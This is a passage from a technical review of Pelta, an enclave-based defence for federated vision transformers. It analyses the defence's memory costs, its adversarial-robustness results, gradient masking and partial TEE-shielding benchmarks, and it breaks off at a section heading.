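| Patch embedding, $768 \times 1{,}024$ | 786,432 |
| Bias added to each patch vector | 1,024 |
| Class token | 1,024 |
| Position embeddings, $197 \times 1{,}024$ | 201,728 |
| Total | 990,208 |

The whole model has about 304 million parameters, so the hidden share is 0.33%, close to the workshop version's 0.350%. For ViT-B/16, the same count gives 0.86%, but the reported figure is 3.61%. The difference may arise because the ICDCS version divided all the memory in the enclave, including activations and gradients, by the size of the model's weights. That would give 1.25% for ViT-L/16 and 3.46% for ViT-B/16.

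The memory figure is right for one image. The enclave holds the image, the same image cut into patches, the 196 patch vectors, the stack after adding the class token and the stack after adding the position embeddings. That makes 905,216 numbers. Each of these numbers and each parameter has a gradient, and each takes four bytes:

$$(990{,}208 + 905{,}216) \cdot 2 \cdot 4 \text{ bytes} = 15.16 \text{ MB}$$

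The same sum for ViT-B/16 gives 11.97 MB, exactly the reported figure.

This fits into OP-TEE's default 30 MB but is five times what Amacher and Schiavoni managed to allocate to one application. The hidden weights alone take 3.96 MB, and each additional image in a training batch adds 7.24 MB. A batch of 24, the size Aldahdooh and colleagues used for federated adversarial training, would take about 182 MB unless the enclave processed the images one at a time or discarded results early.

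The 65.20 KB of memory that Queyrut and colleagues report for BiT-M-R101x3 is much too low, since a single 224-by-224 colour image takes 602 KB at four bytes per value. The workshop version, in which the enclave also ran a pooling step, reports 16.95 MB. An enclave that protects an ensemble of this model and ViT-L/16 would therefore probably need more than the 16 MB upper limit given in the ICDCS version.

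### An attack with a random substitute

Queyrut and colleagues tested Pelta on 1,000 correctly classified images from each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They ran five attacks (FGSM, PGD, MIM, C&W and APGD) on each model, first with full access and then without the hidden quantities.

In the second case, the attacker still needs a gradient with the shape of the image. They take the gradient at the first clear layer and enlarge it by a transposed convolution, an operation that spreads each entry over a small area of the image according to a kernel, a fixed set of weights. Here the weights are random. For a ViT, a kernel the size of one patch would amount to using a random matrix $\mathbf{R}$ in place of the embedding:

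$$\widetilde{\nabla}_{\mathbf{x}_p^i}\mathcal{L} = g_i\,\mathbf{R}^\top$$

Without the shield, every attack except FGSM reduced every model's robust accuracy to 6.2% or less. The table shows some of the results with the shield.

| Dataset | Model | FGSM | PGD | MIM | C&W | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/16 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 99.1% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/16 | 91.2% | 96.2% | 97.3% | 95.8% | 88.9% |
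| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-164 (CNN) | 78.7% | 82.7% | 96.3% | 96.0% | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | BiT-M-R101x3 (CNN) | 90.9% | 74.1% | 83.1% | 98.0% | 57.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-L/16 | 99.2% | 98.9% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | BiT-M-R101x3 (CNN) | 85.4% | 75.7% | 82.9% | 98.8% | 59.8% |
| ImageNet | ViT-L/16 | 94.0% | 93.9% | 97.4% | 99.3% | 86.5% |
| ImageNet | BiT-M-R101x3 (CNN) | 83.8% | 76.8% | 83.2% | 98.2% | 73.4% |

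Under APGD on CIFAR-10, the shield raised the robust accuracy of ViT-L/16 from 0% to 90.6%, but that of the BiT model only from 0% to 57.3%. Shielding both models in an ensemble of the two raised its robust accuracy from 27.2% to 98.8% against SAGA, the attack that blends both models' gradients.

For ViT-L/16, most of the attacks did little more than add noise. When Queyrut and colleagues changed the CIFAR-10 pixels at random within the same limit, the model classified 99.5% of the images correctly, almost the same as under PGD. A random substitute should give this result. If its signs are unrelated to those of the real gradient, about half the pixels change in the direction that raises the loss and half in the direction that lowers it, so their effects mostly cancel. On ImageNet, noise left accuracy at 100%, and the substitute lowered it somewhat. A fixed kernel produces related patterns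 in every patch, which may disturb a model more than independent noise does.

ViT-B/16's results on CIFAR-10 also suggest that the shield left the attacks without a useful gradient direction. With full access, PGD is far stronger than FGSM, but with the shield, FGSM fooled the model in 8.8% of cases and PGD in only 3.8%. FGSM changes every pixel by the full limit, while PGD's small steps can partly cancel each other, so the size of the change apparently mattered more than the gradient's direction. When a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, it is a common warning sign of gradient masking.

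APGD did best against every model in the table, and Queyrut and colleagues describe it as the most sophisticated of the five attacks. It may do better because the attacker can still run the shielded model and read the loss, which APGD uses to adjust its steps and to return to the best image found so far. Even with a poor gradient, APGD can try what are in effect random changes and keep those that work. Pelta isn't meant to stop black-box attacks, which rely only on the model's outputs.

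### Why the shield protects CNNs less

Queyrut and colleagues attribute the difference between the ViTs and BiT to what remains in the gradient at the first clear layer. A convolution's output keeps the image's spatial layout, with each value describing a small area, so enlarging the gradient at that layer shows roughly where a change would raise the loss. A ViT's embedding mixes all 768 colour values of a patch into one vector, so the gradient shows which patches matter but not which pixels inside them. They recommend hiding more layers of a CNN to destroy the spatial information.

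The explanation is plausible, and the results with random noise partly support it. The BiT model scored 98.8% on CIFAR-10 under random noise but 74.1% under PGD, so the enlarged gradient carried useful information. The effect of patch size is less clear. Larger patches should reveal less about location, but ViT-B/32, which uses 32-pixel patches, scored only one point higher than ViT-B/16 under APGD on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 points lower under PGD on CIFAR-100.

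They also suggest that ViTs are generally more robust than CNNs, but their unshielded results offer little support for this, since APGD reduced every model to 0%. They describe the effect of model size as generally positive, but this is also uncertain. ViT-L/16 beat ViT-B/16 by 1.7 points under APGD on CIFAR-10 but trailed it by 0.6 on ImageNet, where the larger BiT model also did worse than the smaller one.

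In the 2023 LexTech Institute blog post *Using enclaves against adversarial attacks in federated learning*, Schiavoni and Queyrut write that Pelta mitigates adversarial attacks by hiding less than 0.01% of a model. Among the reported models, only the BiT CNNs have such a small hidden share, and Pelta protected them less well, with APGD still fooling them in 27% to 43% of cases. They also write that the defence stops adversarial stickers on road signs, but the published experiments tested only small changes spread over the whole image.

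### What the experiments left out

Queyrut and colleagues simulated the enclave in these experiments by withholding the relevant quantities from the attack. The code that Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber published for the CIFAR-10 ensemble runs entirely in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, on a data-centre graphics card. It downloads trained models and describes neither an enclave nor any federated training.

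Neither version of the paper reports a round of federated training. The attacks target a single copy of a finished model, and they apply to other clients only because plain FedAvg gives every client the same weights. The experiments don't show how training behaves when part of each client's model sits in an enclave, and they don't cover clients with different data or personalised models.

A larger limitation is that Queyrut and colleagues assume the attacker knows nothing about the hidden weights and has too little time to train a substitute. They leave stronger attackers, such as one who starts from a public model's embedding, to future work.

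### How much would Pelta slow a device down?

Queyrut and colleagues expect each enclave operation to take between microseconds and a few milliseconds, which would be fast enough for most applications on phones and similar devices, but they didn't measure any delays. Amacher and Schiavoni measured about 110 microseconds to enter the secure world and 47 to leave it on a Raspberry Pi 3B, a cheap single-board computer. That board lacks the hardware to isolate secure memory, so the figures cover only the switching.

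The arithmetic inside the enclave would probably take much longer than the switching. ViT-L/16's patch embedding needs about 154 million multiplications per image, only 0.25% of the model's total, but an enclave normally has to do them without a graphics processor. *TEE-X* (Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) ran DeiT-Small, a ViT that needs about 4.6 billion multiplications per image, inside TrustZone on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and vehicles. This took 4.43 seconds with a simple implementation and 1.80 seconds with vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. At those speeds, ViT-L/16's patch embedding would take roughly 0.15 or 0.06 seconds.

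Training adds a second visit to the enclave for each image. The clear layers send back the gradients $g_i$, and the enclave uses them to compute the weight gradient of $\mathbf{E}$, which takes about as many multiplications as the first visit. For a client with 10,000 images, switching would take about 3 seconds per pass over the data at the Raspberry Pi's speed. The arithmetic would take about 50 minutes in the simple version and 20 minutes with vector instructions. These rough estimates leave out the time to copy data between the two worlds.

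The enclave also has to send its weights to the server without revealing them to the client. Queyrut and colleagues suggest sending them less often and combining updates over larger batches. Under FedAvg, once per round is enough, and for ViT-L/16 the encrypted upload would be about 4 MB. They expect users to notice little because federated training usually runs while devices are idle.

### Whole transformers inside an enclave

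Later systems have made it easier to hide an entire transformer. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) sorts partly hidden networks by what the enclave contains, such as the deepest layers, the shallowest layers or the largest weights. Pelta is one of those that hide the shallowest layers. *Amulet* (2025) notes that such designs share a drawback, since the unprotected part still contains some of what the model has learned. Pelta leaves more than 99% of a ViT-L/16 readable.

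Wang and colleagues' TZ-LLM runs a language model with 8 GB of weights inside TrustZone. It enlarges the secure memory when the model starts and shrinks it afterwards, so other apps lose the memory only temporarily. The secure world also gets temporary use of the device's AI processor. The wait for the first word was 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average, depending on the model and the task, than in an unprotected version that loaded its weights the same way.

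Wilson and colleagues instead shrink the ViT to fit in the trusted hardware's memory. They replace most weight matrices with products of two thin matrices and store the results with four bits per number. They use wider matrices for the layers where disturbance hurts accuracy most. On CIFAR-10, this reduced DeiT-Small from 82.66 MB to 3.48 MB, and accuracy fell from 97.29% to 96.48%. Peak memory was 21.91 MB, within OP-TEE's default limit. The loss was larger on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 79.72% to 76.44% for a 4.63 MB version.

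The compressed model took 1.08 seconds per image inside TrustZone, compared with 1.79 seconds for designs that hide only part of the model and keep switching between the secure and normal worlds. The uncompressed model took 1.02 seconds on the same device's graphics processor. That is very slow for a model of this size and may include start-up time, so the enclave is probably slower relative to the graphics processor than these figures suggest.

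Both systems run finished models rather than training them inside the enclave. To train in a federation, the device would also need secure memory for gradients and for the activations of every layer. In the prototype of Wilson and colleagues, the untrusted side of the device loads the weights and passes them to the enclave, so a dishonest client could copy them on the way unless the server encrypted them first.

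Hiding the whole model still doesn't stop adversarial images. Wilson and colleagues report that attacks on DeiT-Base succeeded 99.4% of the time with full access to the model and 60% of the time with black-box access, which is all an attacker has when the enclave holds the whole model. Pelta hides only 0.33% of a ViT-L/16, yet PGD succeeded against it just 0.8% of the time on CIFAR-10. The models differ, and the attack limits may differ too, but an attacker who can read most of a model can do everything a black-box attacker can. The 0.8% is therefore better evidence about the random substitute than about how safe the hidden embedding makes the model.

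## How much protection remains when only part of the system is hidden?

Hiding part of a system often protects it far less than the hidden share would suggest. When Queyrut and colleagues shielded one of the two models in an ensemble, attacks still succeeded at least half the time. When other researchers hid some of a network's layers, adversarial images built using the visible layers usually fooled it almost as often as when no layers were hidden. In a federation, a single device without an enclave can expose the weights hidden on every other device.

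### What to compare a partial defence with

The success rate of attacks on a partly hidden model means little without two baselines. One is the success rate when the whole model is exposed, and the other is the rate when the whole model is hidden and the attacker sees only its outputs. If $A$ is the success rate, the share of full protection that a partial defence provides is

$$P = \frac{A_{exposed} - A_{partial}}{A_{exposed} - A_{hidden}}$$

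For example, if attacks succeed 90% of the time against the exposed model, 75% against the partly hidden one and 30% against the fully hidden one, then $P = 15/60 = 25\%$.

An attacker who can read part of a model can also run any black-box attack, so $P$ can't exceed 100% if each rate comes from the strongest available attack. A higher value means the attack on the partial defence was too weak.

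Random noise of the same size as the attack is a useful third baseline. If noise fools the model as often as the attack does, the attack's direction is no better than a random one.

### Models in an ensemble

Queyrut and colleagues tested an ensemble of a ViT-L/16 and a BiT model, a large CNN. The ensemble picks one model at random to classify each image. They attacked it with SAGA, which steps along a weighted blend of both models' gradients. For each shielded model, the attacker replaced the missing part of the gradient with a random substitute, as in the tests on single models. The table shows robust accuracy.

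| Dataset | Model | Random noise | No shield | Only ViT shielded | Only BiT shielded | Both shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 99.5% | 28.1% | 99.2% | 14.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | BiT | 98.8% | 25.2% | 0.3% | 78.9% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 98.9% | 27.2% | 49.7% | 46.4% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT | 99.4% | 5.2% | 99.6% | 4.2% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | BiT | 98.3% | 18.3% | 0.2% | 50.0% | 82.2% |
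| CIFAR-100 | Ensemble | 98.9% | 12.2% | 49.5% | 27.5% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet | ViT | 100.0% | 6.3% | 99.2% | 6.1% | 97.5% |
| ImageNet | BiT | 100.0% | 15.2% | 0.6% | 45.5% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet | Ensemble | 100.0% | 10.8% | 49.9% | 25.8% | 87.0% |

The ensemble's scores are almost exactly the averages of the two models' scores. With only the ViT shielded on CIFAR-10, the average is $(99.2 + 0.3)/2 = 49.75\%$, and the measured score is 49.7%. Nearly every attacked image fools the BiT model and hardly any fool the ViT, so the outcome depends on which model the system happens to pick.

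This makes 49.7% a poor guide to the risk when a system sees the same object repeatedly. Suppose a car classifies an altered road sign in ten video frames and picks a model independently for each frame. If the alteration always fools the BiT model and never the ViT, the probability that the car misreads the sign at least once is $1 - 0.5^{10} = 99.9\%$.

The shielded ViT would do better alone. It scored 99.2% in this test, and its lowest CIFAR-10 score in the single-model tests was 90.6%, against APGD. Adding an exposed model to a shielded one roughly halves the system's robust accuracy.

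Shielding one model also makes the other more vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, the BiT model falls from 25.2% with no shield to 0.3% when only the ViT is shielded. With no shields, the two models' gradients sometimes point in different directions, and the attack has to trade progress against one model for progress against the other. With the ViT shielded, only the BiT gradient is useful, so the attack concentrates on the BiT model.

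The exposed ViT falls less far, from 28.1% to 14.1%. PGD aimed at the ViT alone reduced it to 1.2%, so what remained of the BiT gradient apparently still interfered with the attack. An attacker could avoid this by leaving the shielded model out of the blend, which might also work better against a shielded ViT. In Mahmood and colleagues' transfer test on ImageNet, images built on a BiT model alone fooled a ViT-L/16 13.5% of the time. The blended attack fooled the shielded ViT only 0.8% of the time, though the two tests may differ in other ways.

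If the enclave has room for only one shield, the ViT is the better model to protect. Shielding it instead of the BiT model gave the ensemble an extra 3.3 points on CIFAR-10, 22.0 on CIFAR-100 and 24.1 on ImageNet. Queyrut and colleagues recommend shielding both if there is enough memory. In the workshop version of their paper, they estimate that this takes 28.96 MB, just under the 30 MB limit. In the later version, they give a total of less than 16 MB, but the memory they list for the BiT model is too small to hold even one input image.

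With both models shielded, the attack did no better than noise on CIFAR-10. It did 8 points better than noise on CIFAR-100 and 13 points better on ImageNet, almost entirely because of the BiT model.

Queyrut and colleagues' own single-model tests show that even the 98.8% on CIFAR-10 is too high. In those tests, APGD reduced the shielded BiT model's accuracy to 57.3% under the same limit on pixel changes. If an attacker used the resulting images against the ensemble, its robust accuracy would be only about $(57.3 + 100)/2 = 78.7\%$, even if none of them fooled the ViT. The same calculation gives at most 79.9% on CIFAR-100 and 83.6% on ImageNet.

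### Layers in a model

*No Privacy Left Outside*, by Ziqi Zhang, Chen Gong and colleagues, contains the most thorough comparison of partly hidden networks. They tested five ways of choosing what to hide, each represented by one published system. The main tests cover model theft and membership inference (working out whether a picture was in the training data), and an appendix covers adversarial images. All the image models are CNNs.

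The theft attack uses the fact that developers often start from a public pretrained model:

1. The attacker downloads a public model with the same architecture as the victim.
2. They overwrite its layers with whatever layers of the victim they can read.
3. They ask the victim to label a few images, fewer than 1% of the number in its training set, and train the copy on the answers.

Against a fully hidden model, the attacker has to skip the second step. The table shows the CIFAR-10 accuracy of the stolen copy of a ResNet-18 and the resulting value of $P$. The last two columns give the average accuracy of each attack as a multiple of its accuracy against a hidden model, over 12 combinations of network and dataset.

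| What the enclave hides | System | Accuracy of the copy | $P$ | Theft, average | Membership inference, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 95.91% | 0% | 4.28× | 1.39× |
| Last layer | DarkneTZ | 87.55% | 11% | 3.92× | 1.28× |
| First four layers | Serdab | 93.94% | 3% | 4.03× | 1.34× |
| Largest 1% of weights, activation functions | Magnitude | 89.92% | 8% | 3.91× | 1.25× |
| Random 20% of layers | SOTER | 92.61% | 4% | 3.76× | 1.16× |
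| Activation functions, with the other layers disguised | ShadowNet | 91.58% | 6% | 4.28× | 1.39× |
| Everything | None | 19.88% | 100% | 1.00× | 1.00× |

None of the five systems came close to full protection. In their introduction, Ziqi Zhang and colleagues give slightly different averages for theft, with 3.76 to 3.92 times for partly hidden models and 4.24 times for exposed ones. In *TEESlice*, an extended study of 20 combinations, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found 3.85 to 4.56 times for partly hidden models and 4.57 times for exposed ones.

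The averages mask large differences between datasets. For ResNet-34, hiding the largest 1% of weights gave 97% of full protection against theft on CIFAR-10, but only 10% on CIFAR-100.

Disguising the exposed weights didn't help either. ShadowNet shuffles a layer's filters and adds random masks to them. The attackers removed the masks by subtracting filters from each other, then matched each filter to the most similar one in the public model, which recovered more than 95% of the original positions. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes later attacks on language models that also match disguised weights to a public model.

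### Adversarial images from partly hidden networks

In their appendix, Ziqi Zhang and colleagues also used the stolen copies to build adversarial images, using seven steps of PGD and changing each colour value by at most 0.03. They then measured how often these images fooled the victim. This is close to what a dishonest client would do, except that the client would already have helped train the victim.

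Images built on exposed models fooled the victim at least 98.8% of the time in all 20 combinations. With the last layer hidden, the success rate was still at least 95.2%. With a random 20% of layers hidden, it was above 97% in 18 of the 20 combinations. Against fully hidden models, it was between 4% and 27%.

Hiding the largest weights again gave erratic results. Attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time in 18 combinations but less than 9% of the time in the other two, both of which used ResNet-34.

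Serdab, which hides the first four layers, would be the closest comparison with Pelta, but its printed success rates for adversarial images repeat the figures from a different measurement, so they can't be used. A separate experiment, which varied the number of hidden layers, provides some of the missing evidence.

### The missing sweet spot

If hiding a few layers isn't enough, a defender could hide more. The ideal setting, or "sweet spot", is the cheapest one that brings the attack down to roughly its success rate against a fully hidden model:

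$$C^* = \arg\min_C\ \text{cost}(C) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |A(C) - A_{hidden}| < \Delta$$

Here $C$ is a choice of what to hide, $\Delta$ is the tolerated difference, and the cost is the share of the model's calculations that run inside the enclave. Ziqi Zhang and colleagues hid more of the model step by step and recorded where each attack reached this level. The table averages their results over five CNNs and four datasets.

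| Hidden part | Theft | Membership inference | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first layer onwards | 93.5% | 71.3% | 94.4% |
| From the last layer backwards | 82.7% | 21.0% | 93.4% |
| Largest weights | 82.2% | 53.2% | 84.3% |
| Random layers | 97.0% | 46.0% | 99.2% |

Hiding the last layers works fairly well against membership inference but not against adversarial images. Defenders who hid layers from the input onwards, as Pelta does, had to hide the whole network in 17 of 20 combinations to match full protection against adversarial images. In the other three, they had to hide 56%, 56% and 76% of it.

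It is also hard to predict how much of the model to hide. An enclave protecting AlexNet, an early CNN, from theft by hiding its last layers had to run the whole network for CIFAR-10 but only 39% of the calculations for STL-10, a similar dataset. A defender would have to search for the right amount again for every model and dataset, and in federated learning the model changes every round.

This criterion is strict because a defence that stops most attacks still fails if full hiding stops slightly more. The attacker also has the advantage of knowing a public model from which the victim was trained. This assumption is realistic because federated ViTs usually start from public models.

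### Dividing the model before training

Ziqi Zhang and colleagues argue that hiding only part of a model fails because defenders train the model before dividing it. Training on private data changes weights throughout the network, so whichever part stays outside the enclave exposes some of those changes.

Their own system, TEESlice, divides the model before training on the private data. A public pretrained network with fixed weights stays outside the enclave. The defender adds small parts, called slices, that connect nearby layers, and trains only these on the private data. It then removes the least important slices as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's. The enclave holds the remaining slices and the activation functions.

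The enclave must also protect the values it exchanges with the graphics processor, because they would otherwise reveal what the slices compute. It adds a random number to each value it sends and later subtracts that number's effect. Suppose a layer outside the enclave multiplies by 3, and the secret value is 5. The enclave adds 9 and sends 14, the graphics processor returns 42, and the enclave subtracts $3 \cdot 9 = 27$ to get 15. The real system uses remainders after division by a large prime, so the number it sends reveals nothing about the secret value. This masking works only for linear layers, so the activation functions stay inside the enclave.

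TEESlice ran an average of 4.95% of the calculations in the enclave across the 12 combinations in the main tests. Models stolen from it were 1.23 times as accurate as those stolen from a fully hidden model, and membership inference was no better than guessing. Adversarial images fooled the model 1% to 27% of the time, about the same as with full hiding. On a desktop computer with an Intel enclave and a graphics card, TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images per second, compared with 2 to 8 for the enclave alone and 103 to 495 for the unprotected graphics card.

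The random numbers have to be new every time. Li and colleagues note that preparing them takes about as much computation as running the layer itself, which makes reuse tempting. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) presents an attack that combines several queries to break systems that reuse random numbers.

Like TEESlice, *TensorShield* (2025) may give strong protection with a small enclave. It selects critical groups of weights separately for each model and dataset, and reports theft at 1.03 times the level for a fully hidden model. It also confirms that the effect of hiding the first or last layers varies greatly between models and datasets.

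TEESlice resembles federated systems in which clients train only a small low-rank module on top of a public ViT. A federation could in principle keep that module in an enclave, and Li and colleagues have already combined TEESlice with low-rank adaptation for language models. But TEESlice protects models that are already trained. In a federation, the enclave would also have to train the slices and hide their gradients, and every client's enclave would hold the same slices.

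### What is missing from Pelta's measurements

The benchmark tested CNNs against attackers who filled the hidden layers with weights from a public model, whereas Queyrut and colleagues tested ViTs against an attacker who used random numbers, so the benchmark doesn't prove that Pelta fails. However, it shows that results for one partly hidden model are weak evidence about others. Pelta's tests also lack two measurements that the benchmark includes.

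Nobody can calculate $P$, the share of full hiding's protection that partial hiding keeps, for Pelta without results from an attack on a fully hidden model, but a rough estimate looks suspicious. Wilson and colleagues measured a 60% success rate for black-box attacks on another ViT. If that rate also applied to ViT-L/16, $P$ for PGD on CIFAR-10 would be $(98.8 - 0.8)/(98.8 - 60) = 253\%$, but $P$ cannot exceed 100% when the attacks are sufficiently strong.

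The effect of depth is also unmeasured. Queyrut and colleagues recommend hiding more layers of CNNs, but they tested only one depth for each model. A proper test would hide the patch embedding, then add one block at a time until the whole ViT is hidden, and let the attacker choose the best attack at each stage.

Such a test might show that the safe depth doesn't fit in a phone's enclave. One block of ViT-L/16 has about 12.6 million weights, or 50 MB at four bytes each, which exceeds the 30 MB limit. A block of ViT-B/16 takes 28 MB, which also exceeds the limit when added to the 12 MB that Pelta already needs for that model. Defenders would have to compress the blocks or use devices with larger enclaves.

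### Devices in a federation

With plain FedAvg, hiding the first layers on most devices is not enough, because every device uses the same weights. Suppose 999 of 1,000 clients run Pelta and one has no enclave. To let that client train, the server has to send it the complete model in readable form, including the patch embedding. The client's owner can then compute exact input gradients and build adversarial images with ordinary PGD. Those images also fool the 999 shielded devices, because an enclave hides the model's computation without changing its output.

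Protection therefore doesn't grow in proportion to the number of shielded devices. If each of $N$ devices independently has a probability $p$ of leaking the weights, the probability that they stay secret is

$$(1 - p)^N$$

With $p = 0.1\%$, this is 37% for 1,000 devices and less than 0.01% for 10,000. The same formula applies if every device has an enclave but a few enclaves can be broken, a possibility that Queyrut and colleagues exclude.

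Selecting clients at random only delays the leak. If the server picks 10% of the clients in each round, a given client has a 99.5% chance of receiving the model at least once in 50 rounds. One old copy may be enough for an attack, since Li, Gao and Wang found that images built on an outdated copy of a federated ResNet-50 fooled the finished model at least 90% of the time.

Enclaves also vary widely between devices. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) puts the secure memory of small TrustZone-M chips at tens of kilobytes, while the patch embedding of a ViT-Base alone takes 2.4 MB. Such chips are too small to run a ViT-Base anyway, but powerful computers have a similar problem. Li and colleagues point out that ordinary graphics cards can't protect the data they process. An Nvidia H100 can, but in June 2024 it cost more than 15 times as much as a GeForce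 RTX 4090.

The server could exclude every client without a suitable enclave and use attestation to check the rest. This keeps the weights secret but gives up the excluded clients' data, which is a serious loss if only they have pictures of certain classes.

Another option is to train a separate patch embedding for unshielded clients and average only the later layers across all clients. An attacker on an unshielded client would then know a different embedding from the one on shielded devices. But if both embeddings started from the same public model, they might stay similar enough for attacks to transfer. Queyrut and colleagues didn't test either option or any federation in which only some devices have enclaves.

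## Can an attacker work around the hidden layers?

An attacker can probably work around Pelta's shield on a ViT. The hidden patch embedding is linear and its output has to leave the enclave, so anyone who can read that output can calculate the hidden matrix from five images. Nobody appears to have tried this on Pelta. Other attacks don't need gradients, and Queyrut and colleagues say that Pelta doesn't defend against them.

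### Why withholding gradients often fails

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making gradients useless to an attacker. The paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of on-off flags. With ten flags, a value of 0.66 switches on the first six. A tiny change in colour usually doesn't change any flag, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't use it to choose how to change the image. Athalye and colleagues ran images forwards through the real flags but replaced each flag with a smooth ramp when they calculated gradients. The defence had 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the attack its creators had designed, and 0% against this one.

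The general method is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). For a network whose first layer $f^1$ blocks the gradient, it works like this:

1. The attacker finds a differentiable function $g$ with $g(x) \approx f^1(x)$.
2. They run the image forwards through the real network, including $f^1$.
3. On the way back, they use the derivatives of $g$, written $J_g$, in place of the missing ones:

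$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} \approx J_g^\top J_2^\top J_3^\top\, \nabla_o \mathcal{L}$$

The gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. Using $g$ for both the forward and backward passes is much less effective, presumably because the attacker then optimises the image against the wrong network.

These results don't refute Pelta by themselves. The nine defences were supposed to resist attackers who could read every weight, while Pelta is only supposed to resist attackers who can't read the first layer. If that layer stays secret, the missing gradient is a real obstacle, and an attacker must either find a good enough $g$ or manage without one.

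### What an adaptive test requires

Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence should assume the attacker knows the architecture and the training algorithm and can submit queries. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, since making an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make a model more robust. An adaptive attack should follow only after the defender has fully specified the defence. They suggest scoring each image by its result under the most damaging attack.

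Pelta's results list each attack separately. If all five attacks used the same 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the shielded ViT-B/16 withstood every attack on at most 88.9% of them, its score against APGD. That share could be as low as 69.4% if no image fell to more than one attack.

FGSM was more effective than PGD in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset tested with Pelta's shielding. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a warning sign of obfuscated gradients.

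*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) breaks an evaluation into four steps: run the defended model, make it differentiable, take one FGSM step to check that the gradient points in a useful direction, and only then run a long attack. Pelta's test on ViT-L/16 fails the third step, because FGSM did hardly more damage on CIFAR-10 than random noise.

Carlini and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could break defences without help. The best agent broke 11 of 51 real implementations, and the agents' costs ranged from about $0.50 to $4 per defence. The agents used models from early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so defenders shouldn't count on custom attacks remaining slow or expensive to develop.

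Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty published defences that researchers have shown to be ineffective. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a continuing cycle of new defences and adaptive attacks that break them, and notes that adversarial training has held up, though it reduces clean accuracy. Privacy defences have the same problem. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that when defences alter gradients to stop attackers from reconstructing training images, attackers can make simple adaptive changes and recover substantially more private information than the standard tests suggest. According to *Auto-ART*, no single test yet covers every kind of defence.

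### How much the substitute matters

The closest measured parallel to Pelta comes from defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) included attackers who could run the compression step but not compute gradients through it. The table shows the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50, a CNN, behind two such defences. The attack was ten-step PGD with a limit of 8/255.

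| Gradient that the attacker uses | Hyperprior | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.73% | 61.72% |
| The defence's own gradient | 78.72% | 23.92% |
| Classifier alone, ignoring the defence | 27.16% | 57.36% |
| Defence treated as if it changed nothing | 3.18% | 50.77% |
| Network trained to imitate the defence | 0.02% | 26.64% |

Hyperprior's own gradient is useless to an attacker, so Hyperprior looks almost perfect against attacks that use it. In a separate 400-step test, replacing that gradient with a random vector gave nearly the same accuracy (78.74% compared with 79.18%). The protection disappeared when the attacker used a trained substitute instead. The most effective adaptive attack also reduced the accuracy of a ViT-B/16 behind Hyperprior to 0.00%. With CRDR, the model still classified about a quarter of images correctly against attacks with good gradients, so some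 of CRDR's robustness is real.

Queyrut and colleagues tested Pelta against an attacker who replaced the hidden layer with a random kernel, and such a test can't distinguish between these two kinds of defence. They describe the attack as BPDA, but BPDA requires a function that resembles the hidden layer, and a random kernel doesn't.

A defence that compresses a picture leaves it looking like the original, so an attacker can start by assuming that the defence changes nothing. That assumption doesn't work for a patch embedding, which turns 768 colour values into an abstract vector, so the attacker has to learn the embedding or start from a public one.

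### Queyrut and colleagues' replies

Queyrut and colleagues discuss BPDA and give three reasons why it would be difficult in practice.

They say the attacker has limited time and a limited number of passes before the shared model becomes obsolete. This may slow an attack during training, but the model stops changing once training ends. Even during training, Li, Gao and Wang's results for a federated CNN suggest that adversarial images built on an old copy of the model usually still work on newer ones.

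Queyrut and colleagues also assume the attacker knows nothing about the first layers. This is unrealistic for most federated ViTs, which start from public pretrained weights. They concede that an attacker could start from a common public embedding, but say the defender can prevent this by training their own first layers.

The attacker needs only the signs of the input gradient, so a public embedding doesn't have to match the hidden one closely. Suppose a share $q$ of the signs is right and the mistakes are unrelated to the size of the gradient. To a first approximation, one step then raises the loss by

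$$(2q - 1)\,\epsilon \sum_j |g_j|$$

where $g_j$ is the true gradient at colour value $j$. A random substitute has $q = 0.5$ and achieves nothing. With $q = 0.9$, the attacker keeps 80% of the full effect. Nobody seems to have measured $q$ for a public embedding and its fine-tuned version.

Training a private embedding might help less than it seems. If the later layers come from a public model, they were trained on vectors from the public embedding. A new embedding that works well with them may therefore be similar to the public one, at least for ordinary pictures. Training the whole ViT from scratch would avoid this but lose the benefits of pretraining.

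Training a substitute plausibly gets harder as the defender hides more layers, until it takes resources comparable to those of the whole federation. But Pelta hides only 786,432 embedding weights in a ViT-L/16, and an attacker who can read the enclave's output doesn't need to train anything.

### Recovering the embedding from five images

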